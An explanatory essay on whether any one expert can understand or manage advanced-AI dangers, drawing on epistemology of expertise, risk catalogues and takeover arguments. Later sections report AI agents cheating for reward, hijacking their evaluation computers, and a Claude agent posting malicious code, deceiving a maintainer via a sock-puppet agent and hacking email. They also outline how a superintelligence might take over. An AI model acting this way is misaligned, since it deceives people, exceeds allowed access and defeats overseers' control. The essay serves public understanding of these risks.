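# Can any one expert understand or manage the dangers of advanced AI?

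## What would it mean to understand or manage the dangers of advanced AI?

Advanced AI is a loose name for today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their likely successors. These systems learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can write, code, plan and act on a computer across many kinds of work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable systems and are often called frontier labs. A common claim is that the dangers of these systems exceed what any one person can understand, predict or manage.

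The claim that no one expert can understand or manage the dangers of advanced AI combines three claims. The first is that no one understands the whole danger, from the mathematics inside the models to the politics of the states that buy them. The second is that no one can reliably predict what harm will come, how bad it will be or when. The third is that no one person could keep the danger in check alone, however well informed. People easily move from one claim to another because each seems to support the others.

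People can manage the dangers of flying even though nobody understands a whole airliner. The engineers who design turbine blades cannot check the flight-control software, and neither they nor the software engineers know much about how tired crews behave. Analysts can still predict accident rates fairly well, because airlines have flown similar aircraft for decades and investigators have written up the crashes. A captain can manage a single flight without knowing any metallurgy, but the safety of flying in general depends on manufacturers, regulators, controllers and mechanics, who each handle part of it.

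A national power grid is well understood but hard to control. The physics has been in textbooks for a century, and operators forecast the next day's demand closely, but a fault on one company's lines can bring down its neighbours'. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut the power in New York and Ontario within hours. However well an operator in Ontario understood circuits, they had no control over the lines in Ohio.

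### What the dangers are

Some dangers come from people who misuse AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes scams, blackmail and cyberattacks that criminals and state-associated groups already carry out with AI's help. Other dangers are accidents. A system may invent a fact, write faulty code or give bad advice, and if it is an agent acting on its own, people have less chance to step in before the damage is done. There is also loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, based on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of their time lacked the capabilities for that. AI could also concentrate power in the few companies or governments that own the strongest systems. Slower social harms include lost jobs,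 weaker critical thinking among people who lean on the tools, and loneliness among a small share of those who use AI companions.

There is no agreed list of the dangers of advanced AI. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected existing lists in *The AI Risk Repository*, a catalogue they have kept updating. They define "AI risk" very broadly, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or using AI. They found 74 frameworks, extracted 1,725 risks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 narrower groups. The groups include unfair discrimination, fraud, environmental harm, weapons, races between developers, and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

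The figure of 1,725 overstates the number of separate dangers. Some entries are headings and others are sub-headings, and different authors often use different words for the same worry. A single word can also have several meanings, as with "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. About one entry in eight was too vague to place in any group or did not describe a risk at all.

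The coverage of each framework is a better clue to how much one person can take in. The average framework touches on 8 of the 24 groups, the widest on 20 and the narrowest on one. Only 7% mention dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. This is weak evidence about understanding, since some authors deliberately confined themselves to one type of AI, and a person can understand a risk without listing it. It does suggest that anyone who relies on one framework will miss most of the field. What counts as the whole danger also depends on who defines it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covered privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on the most capable systems.

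Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how one risk contributes to another. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later asked 272 experts to rate the 24 groups of risks for likelihood and severity.

The question has become more pressing in the past few weeks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the stronger model (Help Net Security, *AI models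 crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

### Understanding, and merely knowing

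Understanding something means being able to explain why it behaves as it does and to work out how it would behave if conditions changed. A person can know that a claim about it is true without being able to do either.

The Riemann proof separates the two unusually cleanly. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks each step of an argument against basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers guard against bugs in the kernel by writing it several times in different languages, because a mistake in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof.

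So mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not follow all the arguments in the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understands it.

That may change. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight and that the Lean code is therefore not a proof. They concede that the proofs mathematicians write are often full of gaps and small mistakes. Even readers who reject their definition can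 accept that the Lean code gives certainty without insight, while proofs written by mathematicians give insight but may contain errors.

Tests of whether an AI system is dangerous have a similar limit. The UK institute knows that two models can break into one particular network, but not whether they would succeed against a staffed defence, or what else they can do that nobody has thought to test. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release. They also note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

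People can agree on the facts of an AI achievement and still disagree about what follows from it. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI more capable than humans, compared it to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him and then describes the opposite possibility, that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, leaving models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both sides accept that the proof exists, but to settle the dispute they would need to understand what produced it.

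The claim that no one understands the whole danger of advanced AI is almost trivial if read strictly, since no one understands the whole of an airliner either. It becomes interesting if someone needs the missing knowledge to judge how great the danger is or what would reduce it.

### Predicting

Understanding a danger includes some ability to predict what would follow under given conditions. Predicting the danger itself also requires knowing which conditions will occur. Seismologists can explain why a fault slips and estimate what a quake of a given size would do to a bridge, but they cannot predict the day a quake will happen. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate next year's house fires in a large city without explaining any one of them.

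How far to trust a forecast depends partly on the kind of doubt behind it. In decision theory, *risk* has a narrower meaning than in the catalogue of 1,725 risks. It means that people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette. Under *uncertainty*, they can list the outcomes but have no firm probabilities for them, as is usually the case when a court is deciding whether to strike down a new law. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, how outcomes arise, how likely they are or how to value them.

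Much about advanced AI looks like deep uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. They report that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the ones that AI replaces. People also disagree about values, including how large the guaranteed everyday benefits would have to be to justify a small chance of an enormous disaster.

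There is also a difference between randomness and ignorance. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the even chance of heads reflects randomness, and no practical study could improve on that estimate. Once the coin has landed and is hidden under a hand, an onlooker will still put the chance at one half, but the outcome is fixed. The estimate now reflects only the onlooker's ignorance, which looking at the coin would remove.

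Much of the uncertainty about AI is like not knowing how a coin has landed because it is covered. Whether an existing model could help a novice make a biological weapon is a fact about that model. In 2025 several developers tested for this, could not rule it out, and released their models with additional safeguards. Whether some novice will make the attempt in a given year is closer to chance. Research can reduce ignorance but can only measure randomness, so it helps to know which is present. A single estimate such as "10 per cent" doesn't distinguish between them. Evidence theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning from incomplete evidence, uses two numbers instead, Belief and Plausibility, and the gap between them shows how much is unknown.

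It also matters who makes the forecast. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of a subject but may or may not predict well. A superforecaster has a measured record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually without specialist knowledge. Knowing a subject does not guarantee accurate predictions of when something will happen. In March 2026 Terence Tao, widely considered the finest living mathematician, said in an interview that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. In October he suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, which adds that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. The proof came in November. Tao's "by 2050" was not strictly wrong, and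 one surprise is weak evidence about how well a profession forecasts.

Forecasts from many people are usually summarised by the median, the middle estimate when all of them are put in order. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 60 per cent, the median is 3 per cent, while the ordinary average is nearly 15, almost entirely because of one person. The median limits the effect of a wild guess, but it ignores how extreme that guess was, even if the person who made it is the only one who knows something. It also hides disagreement, since five people who all answered 3 per cent would have the same median.

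### Managing

Managing a danger requires information about it, the authority to act, and effective ways of acting. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way, asking who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen.

People often have one or two of these without the rest. A researcher who finds a way round a model's safeguards usually has only information. A minister may have the legal power to block a release yet rely on the company that built the model for information, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Some companies publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. After that, even a well-informed government with every legal power has no means of recalling the model.

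Managing these dangers does not require full understanding, and people in other fields have done without it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it dulls pain, relying on long experience with a drug that stayed the same. People managing AI have less time to gain such experience. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

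The word "alone" can also mislead, because one person can be in charge of something that thousands of people run. Heads of government and chief executives, for example, regularly make final decisions on other people's advice. The contested claim is that no single person or company, even with good advisers, has enough information, authority and means to keep the danger within bounds. Hardly anybody would dispute the weaker claim that one person cannot do all the work of keeping AI safe.

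What happened after the December hacking test suggests how the three can be split among different organisations. The AI Security Institute had the information. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose job includes advising organisations on such threats, told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline, Engadget reports. Only the organisations that own those systems can disconnect them.

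## Why might no single person be able to understand them?

The main argument that no single person can understand the dangers of advanced AI owes little to anything peculiar to AI. Philosophers developed it while thinking about physics, medicine and their own profession. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. The danger runs through many fields, from computer science and biology to criminology and international politics.
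2. Each field takes years to master.
3. An outsider cannot properly check a field's claims.
4. So anyone who judges the danger as a whole must take most of that judgement on trust.

Hardly anyone disputes that fields take years to master, and it is hard to deny that the dangers span many fields, since they range from discrimination to weapons. Critics have mostly attacked the claim that outsiders cannot check what experts say. People can also disagree about what follows if no single person can understand all the dangers, because those who rely on trust can still hold true and well-founded beliefs.

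### Believing on other people's evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic argument in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do so for all of them. He called this reliance on what other people know epistemic dependence.

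Suppose a virologist has good evidence that a virus spreads through the air. A minister has none, but has good reason to think the virologist has done the necessary research. Hardwig would call it rational for the minister to believe the virus is airborne, even though the minister's reasons are about the virologist and not the virus. The minister's belief doesn't strengthen the case for airborne spread. However many people pass the claim along, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence itself.

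A layperson may lack the training to do the research behind that evidence, and perhaps the talent to acquire the training. They may be unable to judge the research or even understand it. Hardwig was in this position with relativity, having failed to master first-year calculus. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may even raise a good objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good.

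Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. This matters a good deal for AI, because many of the people who know most about a new model work for the company that sells it. He also granted that when experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, a layperson has no method for choosing between them and must suspend belief or pick a side on non-rational grounds. Experts on AI disagree widely, so his advice to defer is less useful for AI than for lung cancer.

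### Ninety-nine physicists

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, with 99 authors, about charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. One author, William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. It took about 50 person-years to build the equipment and improve the accelerator at Stanford, and then some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the analysis, looking through more than two million photographs and measuring 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took around 280 person-years.

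Nobody could have done this experiment alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. A few people wrote the first draft, but Hardwig warns against assuming that they understood all of it. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the equipment. The example is extreme, but team research was already normal in the field. Of the 42 particle-physics papers that the journal published over three months that year, only five had a single author.

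Hardwig illustrated the pattern with a short chain of people. Alice knows one fact and Bob knows another. Carol relies on Alice and works out what follows from Alice's fact. Dan combines Carol's result with Bob's fact to draw a conclusion, and Erin hears it from Dan. None of them holds all the evidence, so does any of them know the conclusion?

Hardwig saw two ways the conclusion could count as known, and left the reader to choose. Dan and Erin may know it, in which case people can know things without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding them. Or only the group may know it, in which case some knowledge belongs to no individual. A third option, which he found unattractive, is to deny that cooperative science produces knowledge at all. Whichever answer is right, nobody in the chain can explain from start to finish why the conclusion is true.

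Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe the usual reply to Hardwig's dilemma. A layperson who believes an expert normally has indirect evidence, so their trust isn't blind. Several people may have confirmed the claim, the expert may seem honest and competent, and experts in the field may have a record of successful predictions. On this view, if the evidence is good enough, individuals can know what experts tell them, and the dilemma is resolved.

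Miller argues in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community* that a person's own evidence often isn't enough for knowledge. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of an eclipse had confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity, and the *New York Times* reported it the next day. Earman and Glymour argued in 1980 that Eddington had discarded 18 photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the results with those plates included favoured Newton. Miller imagines two newspaper readers. Hyde lives in the world where Eddington fudged the result, and Jekyll lives in one where the experiment was sound. Both read the same headline and correctly believe that Einstein was right, but Miller says that only Jekyll knows it. Since they have the same evidence, the difference must lie in the evidence that other people hold.

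A later historian has defended the decision to leave out the plates. Miller's argument does not depend on Eddington being guilty, though, only on scientists sometimes announcing more than their evidence supports, which Miller thinks is fairly common. A critic could also deny that Jekyll really knows, but the practical problem would remain. Two ministers could read equally reassuring safety reports about two AI models, one based on careful tests and the other on careless ones, and be unable to tell which was which. A company's record over many reports would give them some indication, but would help much less with the first report on a new kind of danger.

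### Arguments that cross many fields

Hardwig's physicists shared a discipline, but in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) the philosopher Elijah Millgram asked what happens when people have to combine work from several. He calls the modern division of knowledge hyperspecialisation, in which fields become so narrow that experts in one cannot assess the work of another. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, give the example of petroleum engineers, who communicate well with each other but struggle to communicate with geologists and geophysicists, even though their subjects are clearly connected. The problem also occurs outside universities, and Millgram admits to having stood on a roof unable to understand what the roofer was saying.

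Fields differ in their vocabulary and in what they count as a good argument, which is why Millgram describes specialists as "logical aliens" to each other in an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*. Specialists still have to use each other's work, even though they neither understand nor share the standards behind it. Even curious and very well educated scholars hold most of their beliefs about other fields on authority, according to Crooked Timber's *Synthetic Philosophy within the division of Labor* (2024).

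Practical decisions are the hardest for one person to understand fully, because the arguments for them tend to cross fields. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of choosing the shielding for a nuclear reactor. The premises come from particle physics, chemists draw inferences from them, and nuclear engineers reach the conclusion. No one person controls every step. Each step can also fail under certain conditions, which philosophers call defeaters, and people outside the field often don't know them.

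Nguyen illustrates this with an exercise for stiff shoulders. A physical therapist recommends it to a patient, who finds it helpful and starts teaching it to friends. The patient does not know that the exercise is meant for people who hunch over laptops, that it does nothing for stiffness after a car accident, or that it makes one rare nerve problem worse. The therapist's advice was correct, but the patient made a mistake by applying it to a new case. Nguyen thinks this is the most threatening of the problems Millgram raises, because finding the best expert in the world would not solve it. Someone testing AI models can make a similar mistake with a fact borrowed from virology.

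### Choosing whom to trust

Millgram doubts that people who cannot check experts' work can choose the right experts, because recognising a real expert seems to require the expertise they lack. Nguyen is less pessimistic, because some fields have a "litmus test", a kind of success that anyone can recognise. A person who cannot follow aeronautical engineering can still trust it because planes do not generally fall out of the sky. People who trust the engineers then have some reason to trust the mathematics that engineers use.

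This is a weaker form of thinking for oneself than understanding the reasons, and Nguyen argues that "thinking for oneself" has always meant several different abilities. A person has *direct autonomy* when they understand the evidence and arguments, *delegational autonomy* when they have good grounds for relying on people whose reasoning they cannot follow, and *management autonomy* when they see how the fields fit together without looking into the details of each one.

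These abilities conflict. Someone who invents a better blood test for dopamine could explain the method to every scientist who might want it, which would give those scientists more understanding but also more chances to misapply it. Or the inventor could set up a laboratory that takes in samples and returns only a measurement and a list of warnings. Nguyen favours the laboratory for most purposes because it gives outsiders fewer chances to make mistakes. On this account, one person could understand how the parts of the AI danger connect but would have to rely on others for the details of each part.

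Litmus tests are least available where the stakes are highest, because nobody can wait to see whether a model helps to cause an epidemic. But they can appear in unexpected places. Anyone with a computer can now run the checker on the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Nguyen listed proofs in number theory among the things a layperson cannot judge. No comparable test exists for a claim about how criminals behave.

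Anyone can tell whether a chess player wins or a mechanic fixes the car, but climate scientists, epidemiologists and toxicologists work on complicated systems in which success may take decades to show. In *Resisting the great endarkenment*, Douglas (2018) argues that such experts can be assessed sooner, and should have to explain to non-experts why they hold their views and reject the alternatives. Outsiders can also learn enough of a field's language to talk with its experts without being able to do the work, although even that takes a lot of effort. Douglas sees hyperspecialisation as partly a product of how universities hire and promote people, so universities could change it by rewarding work that crosses fields.

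Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, replies that an explanation is not enough to establish the quality of the work behind it. A bright class will keep finding objections to a philosophical argument until the teacher moves on, and it takes long experience to know which objections matter. Some people are also very good at their work but bad at explaining it. Millgram recalls a painter whose pictures were full of philosophical intelligence but who was remarkably inarticulate about them over lunch.

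Millgram has doubts about Nguyen's litmus tests too. When a project draws on many fields, it may be hard to tell which one caused a failure, and it is hard to tell which deserve credit for a success. An outsider can learn little about the health of string theory from working reactors. Millgram suggests looking at how a field's results fare in all the other fields that use them, and investigating when several run into trouble. If no field has reason to change which others it relies on, the fields are in what Millgram calls "refractive equilibrium". This method is a sketch, and it can be used only after several fields have run into trouble.

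Millgram's objection seems right if explanation is supposed to guarantee quality, but weaker if explanation is only meant as a filter. Miller and Freiman describe a field study by Wagenknecht in which members of an interdisciplinary team questioned each other about their work and used the answers to decide how far to trust each other. They also relied on cruder signs, such as the prestige of a colleague's institution. However, the team members assessed each other over time, while a minister may hear from an expert only once. Douglas also admits that some fake experts talk very well, and leaves open how to spot them.

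### A chain of five judgements

It helps to put some numbers on this. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new AI model makes a deliberate epidemic more likely. A full answer needs judgements from at least five fields:

- **Model testing:** does the model give a novice real help, beyond what they could find elsewhere?
- **Virology:** would the resulting organism be dangerous?
- **Laboratory practice:** could a novice actually do the work?
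- **Criminal behaviour:** would anyone try, and would they get far before the police noticed?
- **Public health:** how far would the disease spread before health services contained it?

Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time on a question in their own field and 70% of the time on a question outside it, and that a mistake on one question doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. The chance of getting all five questions right is the product of the separate chances. These percentages are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones for this case.

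| Who judges | Calculation | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 0.95 × 0.70⁴ | 23% |
| One person trained in two of the fields | 0.95² × 0.70³ | 31% |
| Five specialists, perfect handovers | 0.95⁵ | 77% |
| Five specialists, four handovers at 90% | 0.95⁵ × 0.90⁴ | 51% |
| Three people who cover all five fields, two handovers at 90% | 0.95⁵ × 0.90² | 63% |

A handover is the point at which one specialist passes a conclusion to another, who may misunderstand it or miss reasons it might not hold. With four handovers, each 90% reliable, the team's chance of getting everything right falls from 77% to 51%. If handovers are less than about 74% reliable, the team does worse than the lone specialist. A team of three in which two members each know two fields does better here than a team of five, because it needs two fewer handovers. Lumsden and Ulatowski think Millgram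 pays too little attention to people who have several specialisms.

The result also depends on how accurate people are outside their own fields. A specialist who was right 86% of the time on the other four questions would match the five-person team with its imperfect handovers. That level of accuracy may be hard to reach. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, remarks that society's official generalists, such as journalists, civil servants and lawyers, often look completely out of their depth when they must deal with a specialist subject quickly.

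A person can reach the right verdict without getting all five right. The danger is real only if the answer is "yes" at every link, so one correct "no" is enough to rule it out. If the laboratory work really is beyond any novice, mistakes about criminals or hospitals don't affect whether a novice can cause an epidemic in this way. But the "no" has to remain correct, and next year's model may be better at coaching a novice through the laboratory work.

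The specialists' errors are probably not independent. Suppose all five rely on the same company report, so that they are all right when it is right and all wrong when it is wrong. If the report is right 95% of the time, all five are right together 95% of the time, rather than 77%. But their failures are harder to notice. When errors are independent and the handovers perfect, about nine in ten failures involve a single wrong judgement, which a colleague might notice because it fits badly with the rest. Specialists who share a bad report are all wrong at once, and they will take their agreement as confirmation.

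A lone specialist's errors are probably related too, since someone inclined to alarm in one field is likely to be so in others. If we don't know how the errors are related, then with the same individual reliabilities, the lone specialist's overall reliability could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, and that of the team with four handovers anywhere from 35% to 90%. These ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that the team is better.

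### How AI differs from particle physics

The argument applies to particle physics as well as to AI. The 99 physicists could not check all of each other's work, but Bugg was still confident that they had measured the particles' lifespan well. So the argument shows that anyone who judges the whole danger depends on other people, which is common in science. To show that the danger is beyond control, one would also need to show, for example, that the people involved cannot find their mistakes before those mistakes do serious harm.

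The argument also leaves out some of the ways specialists work together. Schliesser, drawing on the historian Peter Galison, points out that scientists from different disciplines develop simplified shared languages where their work meets. Many fields also share general tools, such as game theory and Bayesian statistics. Schliesser concludes that people are already doing some of what Millgram calls for.

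However, Schliesser also thinks that machine learning is making the problem worse, because people increasingly rely on machines whose inner workings they cannot see. He doubts that advanced AI will take over, since AI systems would have as much trouble understanding each other as human specialists do, and thinks society is more likely to fall apart by itself. This guess is not very convincing, because copies of a single model share the same training, which covers many fields, so they have much less reason to be logical aliens to each other.

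One of the better reasons to think AI is a harder case than particle physics is that its theory is unsettled. By 1983 physicists largely agreed on what charmed particles were, so they would have looked for a mistake behind any wild result. There is no comparable agreement about when an AI system would pursue goals of its own, or how a model's abilities follow from its training, and even its makers only partly understand how it works. A wild result about AI is therefore harder to recognise as a mistake.

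Experts also have few repeated trials to learn from. The physicists could sift 300,000 events for the 47 they wanted, but nobody has a collection of AI catastrophes to study. Several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and even at 5% a year the chance would be 60%. Parts of the chain are easier to test. Researchers can ask a model the same questions thousands of times and watch novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, but they cannot run repeated trials of a rare and secretive criminal's decisions.

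The pace of change is a less obvious difference, because results in physics age quickly too. Bugg expected another group to measure the lifespan much better within three years, and thought his paper would no longer be of general interest within five. But the particles do not change, so each new team can check the last one's answer. A test of an AI model is about that model, which the company may replace within months. A virologist who takes a year to learn what the testers' results mean may find that the testers have moved on to a different model with different weaknesses.

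## Could one person still grasp the part that matters most?

Someone could accept all of this and still think the central danger is simple. Deciding whether a model makes an epidemic more likely may take five specialists, but on this view the worst outcome follows from a few claims that one careful reader can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, they advise readers to compare the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves.

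Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that anyone understands how advanced AI works inside. That ignorance is one of the steps in their argument.

### The argument in five claims

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the book and goes through its reasoning, which comes down to this:

1. Unless someone stops them, companies will eventually build a superintelligence, an AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task.
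2. Engineers grow such systems through training, and cannot look inside one to see what it will do.
3. Training gives a system goals, and they will differ from the goals its makers intended.
4. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have little reason to keep people alive.
5. In a conflict with people it would win, and they would get no second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They spend little time on when this might happen. They expect companies to build one because some are openly trying, AI could take over much of the research, and no law of physics makes brains the limit of intelligence.

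Training adjusts a model's hundreds of billions of weights over several months, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its makers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it protects its queen and lays traps, whether or not it feels anything. They expect training to produce the wrong goals, by analogy with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" of an AI that doesn't hate anyone, if it uses the world's resources for its own ends and doesn't care about people.

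### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that people can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. For example, a person would need to be about as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. This is their reply to the objection that it seems odd to say both that nobody understands these systems and that one of them would certainly defeat humanity.

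Chess ratings let us quantify this. The weaker player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the gap between the two ratings. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, calculates a 1 in 500 chance against a master rated 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The same formula gives titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish 14, whose rating is estimated at 3549. The formula is crude for such large gaps, but predicting that the stronger player will win hardly requires precision. The stronger player doesn't have to be perfect either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position that the program evaluated as winning when it was heading for a draw, though the program can still easily beat any human.

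We can safely predict that Stockfish will beat a person because its goal is fixed, both sides start with equal pieces, and computers have beaten people in a huge number of games. A superintelligence would have unknown goals and no track record, and people would start with, in chess terms, almost all the pieces. titotal's experiment looked at this kind of handicap, where the weaker player has extra pieces.

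Kraus likewise objects that intelligence is not the same as power. A very clever machine might still need a long time to invent new weapons, and billions of other capable AI systems might stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a machine could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes, and that people would not know how to keep the other AI systems on their side. Their claim that people would lose therefore depends partly on their claim that it is very hard to train AI to pursue the right goals.

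The book includes a three-chapter story in which an AI called Sable escapes, starts a pandemic and covers the Earth with power plants. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that the story is only an example, since nobody can know the real path. A critic who shows that one step would fail has not refuted the argument, just as a beginner who avoids one trap has not beaten the chess engine Stockfish. Kraus has a better objection, that every obstacle in the story is a place to add a defence. Unlike chess players, who cannot change the rules halfway through a game, people can change the conditions under which AI works. Companies could guard their models' weights more closely, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI models could watch the stronger ones.

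Predictions about the final outcome are also hard to test before it happens. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* criticises the whole case for this reason, and treats the book as the closest thing to a standard version of that case. The criticism applies more to the claim that humanity would lose than to the claim about training, because researchers can study how training affects existing models.

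### Christiano's warning

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) republished three public lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026, in which he gave his own overall verdict. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and until this year he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking for himself. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military.

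Christiano's main reason was that training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to pursue high scores and sometimes cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models cheat more cleverly. His chief example was an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thought this followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

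But in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent did treat people as an obstacle, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano said that a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. It then created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

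Christiano's other reason was speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test made of freelance jobs that take people about 10 hours, of which AI systems did fewer than 2% acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. If AI does the same for AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his caveat that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

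Christiano said he had no model or comparable past events from which to calculate the risk, and that any figure would be a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he hopes they won't. In September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In a later podcast interview, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). These could be the same estimate, since 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%.

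Anyone can follow Christiano's reasoning, but checking his evidence is harder. According to Infobae, he has complained that companies hold the key information. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a similar conclusion to his, but could not publish the results. Even Christiano, one of the best-informed people in the field, has to rely on others for part of his verdict.

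thezvi says that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because it suggests that the shape of the argument did not depend on this year's data. The data mainly changed when Christiano expects trouble. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if companies do not slow down, and admitted that AI had moved much faster than he expected.

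### Which claims can anyone check?

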